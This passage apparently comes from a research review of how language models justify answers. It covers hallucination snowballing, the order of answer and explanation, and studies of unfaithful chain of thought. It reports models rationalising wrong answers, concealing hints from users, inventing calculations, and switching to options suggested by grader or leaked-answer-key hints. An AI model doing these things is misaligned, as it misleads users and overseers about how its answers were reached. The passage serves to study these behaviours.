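| DeepSeek, chain of thought | 49.3% | 52.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% | 49.7% |
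| DeepSeek, BiasPrompting | 48.5% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 40.0% | 55.6% |
| Gemma, direct answer | 27.0% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 20.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma, chain of thought | 38.0% | 44.4% | 51.0% | 27.6% | 38.0% |
| Gemma, BiasPrompting | 38.7% | 49.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% | 51.9% |

BiasPrompting beat direct answering in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and its average gain across all 15 was just under three points. It also beat chain of thought in 12, but chain of thought was a weak baseline here because it did worse than direct answering in ten of the 15.

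Vu and colleagues state that all the improvements are statistically significant, which can't be right. DeepSeek's gain on PIQA, for example, amounts to about two questions out of 1,838. When their test is applied to the published percentages, only three gains over direct answering are significant: Mistral's on StrategyQA and Gemma's on CommonsenseQA and PIQA. Gemma had scored close to chance on both when answering directly, so it had a lot of room to improve, as GPT-3 did in maieutic prompting.

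The cause of the gains is also unclear. Vu and colleagues did not replace the justifications with an equal number of ordinary chains of thought, so the extra text may have helped regardless of which options it supported. They also did not test larger models. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested a related approach on questions with several right answers and reports no improvement from worked examples that taught models to reason option by option. But those examples had models evaluate each option rather than argue for it.

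Accuracy can also understate how good a justification is. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) cite research in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible answer to commonsense questions more than 20% of the time. One question asks how Ash will feel after making up for a failed test by retaking it. The official answer is "accomplished", but raters preferred "proud". A model that argues well for "proud" and chooses it is marked wrong. Balepur and colleagues propose grading explanations as well as choices, which would allow partial credit in such cases.

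### Explaining why an option is wrong

A model choosing between options might do better if it could also identify what was wrong with each one. Ordering it to find fault doesn't help much, for the same reason that ordering it to find support doesn't. The prompts in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) tell a model to argue that an option is plausible, or that it is implausible, "no matter what", so a model that follows the second instruction will criticise even the right answer.

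In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) let the models decide which option to reject. They reduced questions from four datasets to two options each, then asked GPT-3.5 and several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models for either the right option or the wrong one. These requests are logically equivalent, because anyone who knows which of two options is right also knows which is wrong. In one version, the models reasoned step by step before choosing, so they weren't explaining an answer they had been given.

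All seven models were less accurate when asked for the wrong option than for the right one, on every dataset, with or without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 found the right option on CommonsenseQA 93.7% of the time and the wrong one 85.3% of the time. On Social IQa, which is about social situations, the figures were 86.5% and 74.8%. The smaller models often seemed to misunderstand the request. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, answering ARC science questions without reasoning, found the right option 81.6% of the time but the wrong one only 26.6%, so it usually gave the right answer when asked for the wrong one.

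Some of the failed explanations were sound until the last step. One question asked which biomolecule does not have a carbon–nitrogen bond, with nucleic acid and carbohydrate as the options. The model correctly wrote that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, then concluded that "carbohydrate" was the incorrect answer. The question already contained a negation, and the request for a wrong answer added another. The gap between asking for the right answer and asking for the wrong one was smaller for larger models. On ARC, with reasoning, it was 25.3 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 6.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Current models handle negation better, so the gap may now be small.

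Another difficulty is that on some questions, elimination can't replace finding the answer, even for a perfect reasoner. If the question is what 2 + 2 × 2 equals and the options are 4 and 6, the natural way to show that 4 is wrong is to work out that the answer is 6. Balepur and colleagues avoided such questions by using only science and commonsense ones. Even so, when LLaMA-2 eliminated options one by one from full-length questions, its accuracy fell with each elimination, because any mistake removed the right answer permanently.

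### Whether the stated reason affects the choice

A model may also give a reason for rejecting an option after it has chosen another. As with rationalisation earlier, the test is whether the choice would have been different if the reason had not held. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested this by changing the facts that models cited against a candidate.

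Each question came with four or six candidates and a short profile of each. A model chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and identified what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again in a fresh prompt. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. He also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

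In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention its director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence didn't change its choice. The sentence about the death was false, but the test only concerned whether the stated gap in the profile affected the choice.

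Such switches were rare. In the main four-option experiment, which had about 380 usable questions, only the missing fact moved the model to the rejected candidate on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence did on 7. The difference is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the net effect is 18 questions, or just under 5%. The corresponding comparison was not significant with six options or with a second set of models. Sentences supplying the missing fact also tended to read more naturally than the irrelevant ones. Among the questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the effect was weaker and no longer significant.

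The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence attracted the model only when it was in the rejected candidate's profile on 36 questions, and only when it was in the unmentioned candidate's profile on 9. Rastogi suggests that the rejected candidate may be the model's second choice, so almost any change to its profile can change the model's choice. The stated reasons were also often false. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were that the profile lacked something it actually contained.

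These experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Rastogi also notes that the experiments can't establish whether a stated reason caused the original choice. But the results suggest that a model's reason for rejecting an option is, at best, weak evidence of what would change its answer.

### Answering from the options alone

A justification might also succeed because of how the option is worded. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options from multiple-choice questions without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did significantly better than they would have by always picking the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 points.

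The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They wrote prompts that only memory could answer, such as the question followed by four identical copies of the right option. The models did little or no better than the baseline on these. The wording of individual options didn't fully explain their accuracy either. On ARC and on MMLU, a test of college subjects, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they were apparently comparing the options.

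A more impressive possibility is that the models inferred the question from the options, which the researchers call abductive question inference. To test this, they had a model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing directly from the options. When the researchers replaced the model's question with a random one from the test, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written.

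The researchers then read a sample of the questions LLaMA-2 had written for ARC. In 43 cases, the model had written an answerable question and picked the officially correct option. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original ARC question. When the model picked a wrong option, its question never matched the original, but it was still usually answerable, and the model's answer usually fitted it.

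Newer models can also answer from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way. The researchers also read the reasoning of three other models. When these models tried to guess the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it didn't. Some correct answers relied on cruder cues. One hidden question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, and the options were "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, but because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

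When a model is prompted to justify every option, its justifications may draw on the same cues. The spoon question's options mention wood, metal, heat and a hand, which is nearly enough to reconstruct the question. A model could write a convincing case for "It draws heat out of the hand faster" without using the question at all. With a less revealing set of options, it might write a better justification for one of them because that option sounds more like a textbook. The model could then choose the right answer in response to the second prompt for a reason unrelated to the question. Having the model write its justifications with the question hidden, or with a random question in its place, would show how much of the improvement remains. Li, Vu and their colleagues do not report this control.

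Removing questions that one model can answer from the options alone doesn't reliably stop other models from doing so. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. He showed Haiku only the options, in random order, eight times for each question, and discarded any question it answered correctly at least five times. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Most of the other models Ovcharov tested stayed close to chance once he allowed for their preference for particular answer positions.

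The options in this examination are statements of law. One right answer is that a child under 14 may "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A model that knows the Ukrainian civil code can recognise the first phrase as genuine, and could presumably justify it more easily. Ovcharov found no such advantage on LEXam, a legal test whose options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. A model can't justify those options until it has read the question.

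## Answering first and explaining afterwards

In the methods so far, the prompt supplied the answer the model had to justify. A model can also choose the answer itself, by opening its reply with "No" or "B" and then explaining why. The explanation is still conditioned on the answer, but the answer depends on what the model can compute before it writes anything. The explanation goes unchecked unless the model or someone else reviews it afterwards.

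### Hallucination snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this with the chatbots of the time in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether any series of flights led from one given city to another, and none did.

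ChatGPT gave its answer, "Yes" or "No", as the first token in 98.4% of its replies, and GPT-4 did so in 95.7%. Average accuracy was 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, and both models justified every wrong answer.

For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The natural way to support "not prime" is to give a factorisation, and because 9677 is prime, any factorisation would have been false.

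Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. One hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. To measure this, they took the false claim from each wrong reply and asked the same model about it in a new session. On average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

Some of these claims were fairly elaborate. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It added that he had graduated from Bowdoin College, which is true, and later gone to Pennsylvania's law school. The law school claim made his Bowdoin degree consistent with the answer GPT-4 had already given. In a separate session, it said his college was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania.

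### What reasoning first changed

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, most of the errors disappeared. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 500.

| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 2 | 374 | 37 |
| Senators | 153 | 0 | 435 | 0 |
| Flights | 410 | 139 | 442 | 21 |

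Errors could still snowball within the reasoning when the models reasoned before answering. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and then listed a flight to city C that did not exist. It rejected that flight when asked about it separately. The models also sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps.

GPT-4 made far fewer errors when it reasoned before answering, though the paper reports that snowballing still occurred in 55 of the remaining 58 (95%). When GPT-4 answered directly, it made 1,086 false claims that it could recognise as false.

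### Commitment and computation

Zhang and colleagues proposed two causes. First, models learn to continue a text coherently, so after "No" a model tends to write reasons for "No". Second, the model does too little computation before the first token. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation can go into one token. Checking by hand whether 9677 is prime means trying 25 prime divisors, and finding a route means following one flight after another. A model can build on steps it has written out, but if it starts with "Yes" or "No", it has to choose the answer without them.

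They cite theoretical results that transformers can't solve problems like these in a single step, unless some standard conjectures about computation are false. But the results apply only to sufficiently large inputs. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so a large network could in principle have memorised them. The theory also doesn't cover the senator questions, where the difficulty is recalling whether anyone fits two descriptions.

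Too little computation can explain why the first word of a reply is wrong. Commitment can explain why the model goes on to make a claim it would reject elsewhere, but not why the first word is wrong, because at that point the model hasn't written anything to be committed to.

Reasoning first both delays the model's commitment to an answer and adds computation, so the improvement in accuracy in this experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

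Another problem is that every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model guessing at random would be right about half the time, but GPT-4 did far worse. It evidently favoured the wrong word, and strongly, since sampling its words more randomly only reduced its error rate from 83.4% to 81.7%. For the prime numbers, this preference is reasonable. Only about one number in nine in that range is prime, so "no" is the best guess for a model that hasn't done the arithmetic. Without any composite numbers in the set, one can't tell whether the models could distinguish them from primes. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how the models would do on a balanced set of questions.

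The separate sessions have a similar weakness. The right answer was "no" whenever the researchers asked whether a proposed factor divided one of the primes, so a model that always answered "no" would have seemed to recognise every mistake. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorisations, and a preference for "no" may explain some of those rejections. ChatGPT rejected only 36.9%, which suggests that most of its false factorisations came from poor arithmetic.

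The flight questions are better evidence of commitment. When the models wrongly claimed that a route existed, they could find the fault in their own route 94% to 97% of the time. But checking a flight against a list is easier than finding a route. A more direct test would be to make a model continue from "Yes" in some runs and "No" in others, and see how its claims change.

A model can also reverse its initial answer, as Zhang and colleagues occasionally saw GPT-4 do. In a more recent example from Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a model was asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get a car washed. Its reply began "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving. In Jo's main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving every time with a ten-line prompt that had it reason before concluding. With two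 versions of a prompt of more than 60 lines, which encouraged it to lead with specifics, it recommended driving in 0% and 30% of runs. This is only an illustration, because Jo tested a single question and the prompts differed in many ways besides the order of reasoning and answer.

### Later comparisons of the two orders

If reasoning first helps by providing computation, it should help most with calculations and least with questions that a model can answer from memory. The effect on calculations is large. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer first, and it got only about 23% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems right. Across three sets of maths problems, the largest loss of accuracy they reported for this model was 67%.

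The effects on multiple-choice questions are smaller and less consistent. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, asked four models to give either the option or the reasoning first. The study started from a well-known error in which models claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then defend the claim. Claude compared the two numbers correctly when asked normally, but incorrectly when told to answer first.

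On MMLU, the test of college subjects, explaining first raised accuracy by 2.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 5.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it lowered accuracy for three of the four models, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. That fits the prediction. The LogiQA results do not, because explaining first slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four models on logic questions, where written steps ought to help.

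Many answers differed between the two orders, even though the differences in accuracy were small. Depending on the model and dataset, the two orders produced the same answer 66% to 90% of the time. Gemini gave different answers to about a third of the LogiQA questions, but its accuracy differed by only 1.8 points because the changes largely cancelled out. Running the same prompt twice would probably also change some answers.

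Xie's examples show that either order can go wrong. In one, Claude was asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When it answered first, it said "no", then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka had won the literature prize in 1986, but argued that he had won it as an individual and not for his country. When it reasoned first, it took the same fact as grounds for "yes", the official answer. So answering first can lead a model to explain away a fact without inventing anything.

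The other question was when to watch out for vampires. Claude chose the correct option, that vampires aren't real, when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it acknowledged this but then discussed vampire stories and chose "at night".

Xie then showed the models both of their replies and asked for a final answer. This usually did slightly better than either order alone, but a majority vote over three differently worded prompts did nearly as well. When both replies contained the same mistake, the model almost always repeated it.

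Asking for an explanation afterwards should affect an answer very little, since the model writes the answer first. Any effect would come mainly from the request itself, which changes the prompt. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured this by having three models answer survey questions about affordable housing as various residents. They compared each choice with the one the same model made when it didn't have to explain.

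| Model | Same choice when explaining afterwards | Same choice when explaining first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Having Qwen and Gemma write an explanation after answering rarely changed their choice, but having them write one first often did. The contrast is weaker for Phi-4, whose choices often changed in both formats. These are opinion questions with no right answer, so the results can't show whether the changes were improvements.

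Models that answer questions about images vary even more in whether explaining first helps them. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. One task was to judge whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On contradictions, Qwen's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was 79.2% when it explained first and 52.1% when it answered first. LLaVA scored higher when it answered first (75.6%) than when it explained first (62.4%). On the 70 hardest questions in a multiple-choice set, Qwen got about three more right when it explained first, while LLaVA got seven fewer right.

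Some of these differences may reflect a preference for one option over another. In another task, the models had to choose which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was correct, Qwen scored 71.5% if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second image was correct, it scored 55.5% and 82.5%, respectively. Averaged over both cases, the scores were almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%. If Liang and colleagues had used only questions that all had the same correct answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, either order could have looked far better than the other.

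When a model reasons first, faulty reasoning can also lead it to a worse decision. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the car maker Li Auto studied models that turn camera images into driving commands or robot movements. When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its F1 score on navigation fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Models that decided first and explained afterwards did better than models that reasoned first or gave no reasoning. However, the researchers had also trained the models in these different orders, so the results don't isolate the effect of order when a model is in use.

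### Delaying the answer in diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, so an answer printed first is fixed before the explanation is written. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts most confidently. It can therefore settle an answer late even if the answer appears at the start. LLaDA, a diffusion model that Yu and colleagues tested, scored about 55% on GSM8K whether the answer came before or after the explanation. On separate arithmetic problems with the answer printed first, it settled the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for a simple sum and about 203 for the hardest formula.

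Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used this flexibility in *Answer First, Reason Later* to change when a model commits to an answer. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option ones, using answers to other questions as the wrong options. The response had 280 blanks for reasoning and one for the answer letter. In one condition, the model couldn't fill in the answer until step 140, about halfway through. In a control condition, the same restriction applied instead to a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled in at almost the same time as the answer.

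| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer beat the control by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points. Because the total number of steps was the same in every condition, this separates the two proposed causes better than the 2023 experiment does, though not completely. A delayed answer comes after more steps and can draw on more finished reasoning, so the gain may come from the computation that answering early cuts short.

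The answer letter may also matter simply because it is an unusually influential token. The format also encouraged the model to settle on an answer early. LLaDA-8B did so about 2% of the way through this task, compared with 23% in ordinary responses to harder maths problems. The benefit may therefore not be the same size in ordinary responses.

Yeom and colleagues also found that a diffusion model may settle its answer before generating the reasoning, even when the reasoning is printed first. On ordinary GSM8K questions, LLaDA-8B settled its answer before most of the reasoning in 15.9% of responses. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised this to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%.

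### Asking recent models for an explanation

Users often ask for an explanation without saying whether it should come before or after the answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested the effect of such requests on 38 models with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation" and with or without a red herring, an irrelevant passage. Every model answered each version five times, for a total of about 45,000 graded replies.

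Asking for an explanation raised average accuracy from 49% to 56%. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and asking for an explanation did not detectably reduce that drop.

| Version | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Without the red herring | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| With the red herring | 43.6% | 49.1% |

The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 11.6 points without the request to explain and by 13.1 points with it, a difference well within chance. When asked to explain, the model often used the passage in its reasoning. With both the passage and the request, its answer followed from its written reasoning in 84.6% of replies, but only 49.1% of answers were right. At least 35% of the replies were therefore coherent but wrong, so coherence alone is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

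Models explained 58.3% of their answers without being asked and 92.8% when asked, so the gain from the request is probably smaller than the benefit of writing an explanation. If the request helped only by adding explanations that would otherwise have been missing, the whole gain came from about 35% of replies, which implies an improvement of roughly 18 points in those replies. The true figure is probably lower, because the request may also have made other explanations more thorough.

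These results don't show that explaining a fixed answer helps. Models were free to work through a problem before answering, and the problems were not multiple-choice, so there were no listed options to defend. The request more likely improved accuracy by leading models to write out more of their working. Replies became about 10% longer for models that reason by default and about twice as long for those with no reasoning mode. The accuracy gain is an average over all the models, so it may be larger for some kinds than for others.

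### Models that reason before replying

Zhang and colleagues could treat the first word of a reply as the first thing the model had written, but many models now write a separate block of reasoning before their final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes this format, and 17 of the 38 models in Akimitsu's experiment used it by default.

If such a model replies "B, because metal conducts heat faster", it may be reporting a conclusion it reached in the reasoning block, so the explanation needn't be a rationalisation even though it follows the answer. Telling the model to answer first changes only the order of the visible reply. The model can also try all 25 divisors of 9677 before it writes "Yes", which largely removes the shortage of computation.

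The model still writes the visible explanation as new text, with the answer already in its context. The explanation may leave out doubts or failed attempts that appeared in the reasoning, and a reader who sees only the reply can't tell. The reasoning can also go wrong in the same way as a direct answer, if an early mistake leads the model to make further claims that support it. On the economics problems, models that reason by default were more accurate overall than models with no reasoning mode. The red herring lowered their accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode, but chance could explain that difference.

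Even when a model reasons first, the reasoning may not determine the answer. The prompt may already suggest one, or the answer may be fixed before the model starts to write. Researchers investigate this second possibility by trying to read the answer from the network's internal activity.

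## Explaining when the prompt suggests a wrong answer

Someone asking about the two spoons might add, "I think the answer is A." The model is still free to disagree. If it chooses A and explains that metal loses heat faster, a reader can't tell whether the argument about heat or the user's remark led to the answer. Researchers investigate this by asking the same question with and without the remark.

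### Suggested answers and misleading patterns

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, which tested GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the correct option in every worked example was A, which led the models to choose A on the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models reasoned before answering, but their reasoning supported the option they had been steered towards and almost never mentioned the suggestion or the pattern.

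*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 answers a question about oil spills and plant nutrients. With a neutral prompt, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose option A. With a prompt that favoured B, it argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. Each argument fits its answer, so the prompt's effect is visible only when comparing the two.

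Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong option with a hint than without one. A user's suggestion raised the rate by 23 percentage points. Placing a wrong answer in the model's own earlier reply and asking it to explain raised it by 33 points. Including an argument for the wrong option had the largest effect, 67 points, even though the user said they didn't know whether the argument was correct. BiasPrompting also puts arguments for wrong options in the prompt, but it includes one for every option.

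GPT-3.5's biased reasoning was often hard to spot. One question asked what would produce stronger economic growth, and the prompt included an example that wrongly gave "a falling stock of capital goods" as the answer. In one response, the model wrote that a falling stock was unlikely to produce growth, then chose it anyway. In another, it argued that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in more efficient technology. This second argument is false but coherent, and coherent arguments for the wrong option favoured by the prompt made up 27.2% of all GPT-3.5's responses to the MMLU questions.

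### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write long reasoning before replying. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

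Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influencing the model if the answer changed to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

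| Claim in the prompt | Answers changed to the hinted option | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag labelled "answer key" contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

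The sixth hint moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text. Each hint was tried 5,976 times, and this one changed only 186 answers.

Across the five text hints, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influences. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient and the model may have changed, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

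Results also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. The models evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without indicating that the professor's opinion affected their answer. A model can mention the opinion and then justify the same option as if the opinion had no influence.

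Some changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. The 186 changes after reordering give a rough idea of how often a model picks the target option for other reasons. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were unrelated to the hint, and the model mentioned the hint in none of them, then it acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the rest.

Users who see only the final reply are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Keyword searches found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning blocks but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Some replies may have been too short to mention the hint, since the prompt asked the model to select one answer.

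Models may also be more likely to disclose harmful hints than helpful ones. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful hint in fewer than 2%. A model can therefore get a correct answer from a hint that its reasoning doesn't mention.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any written account of a network's computation has to leave things out. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 hint-influenced responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. When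 the hint was in the metadata, sampling more responses made little difference. These results are a weak defence of any single explanation, because a user normally reads only one.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. It separates two ways in which a hint can change an answer. Let E be the reasoning a model writes without the hint H, and let E′ be the reasoning it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

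direct effect = p(hinted answer | Q, H, E) − p(hinted answer | Q, E)

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | Q, E′) − p(hinted answer | Q, E)

The direct effect is the change in the answer from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from substituting the hint-influenced reasoning while leaving the hint out. With the professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was significant for all three models on all three datasets, so the reasoning helped to change the answer and was not purely rationalisation. But a reader wouldn't know that the hint had shaped that reasoning. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, and that fits rationalisation better.

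The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why models leave hints out. A model writes down intermediate results that it will need later, such as the decimal value of a hexadecimal number. A hint is already in the prompt, so it can influence several steps without the model needing to restate it.

A model's internal activity can show that a hint influenced its answer even when the text doesn't. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied responses in which three small open models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have been the same without it. The classifier did this better than GPT-5 nano, which read the full reasoning.

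Their most effective hint was an answer, right or wrong, placed in the model's own earlier reply and followed by a request to explain it. In Young's experiment, claiming that the model had once given the answer was the least effective of the text hints. The two experiments used different models, but the contrast suggests that an answer already in the conversation has a much stronger effect than a claim that the model once gave it.

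### Working backwards from a hint

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how a hint produced one line of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to reach 4. It had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, though the written steps look like an ordinary calculation. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.

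The researchers found this by building a replacement model, which approximates the original network using components called features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a particular number, whereas a single neuron in the original network may respond to many unrelated things. They then graphed which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Features for the 4 in the hint and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which led to the digit the model wrote.

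The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the original model. Suppressing its features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new answer.

Two comparisons help explain this. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. So in the cosine problem, the hint replaced a guess, and the model made up its working even without a hint.

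Changing the suggested answer would have revealed the dependence without any tracing. Tracing also shows the route from the hint to the answer, including a division that appears nowhere in the text. However, the method gives the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the computation. Here, they already suspected what they would find, and the graph couldn't show why the model used the hint at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that interpreting a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) keeps the graphs compact by tracing only selected sentences of reasoning.

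### When following a hint is reasonable

Changing an answer because of a hint can be reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to B and 10% each to A, C and D. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for A should rise to 75%. If the expert is right only half the time, it should rise to only 25%, and the model should stay with B. Switching to an answer attributed to a Stanford professor may therefore be reasonable, even if the experimenter invented the professor's opinion.

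Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how far this explains the behaviour of Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took questions the models had answered correctly, added claims that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claims. Experts and textbooks were far more persuasive than users, though users were more persuasive than an unnamed third party. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

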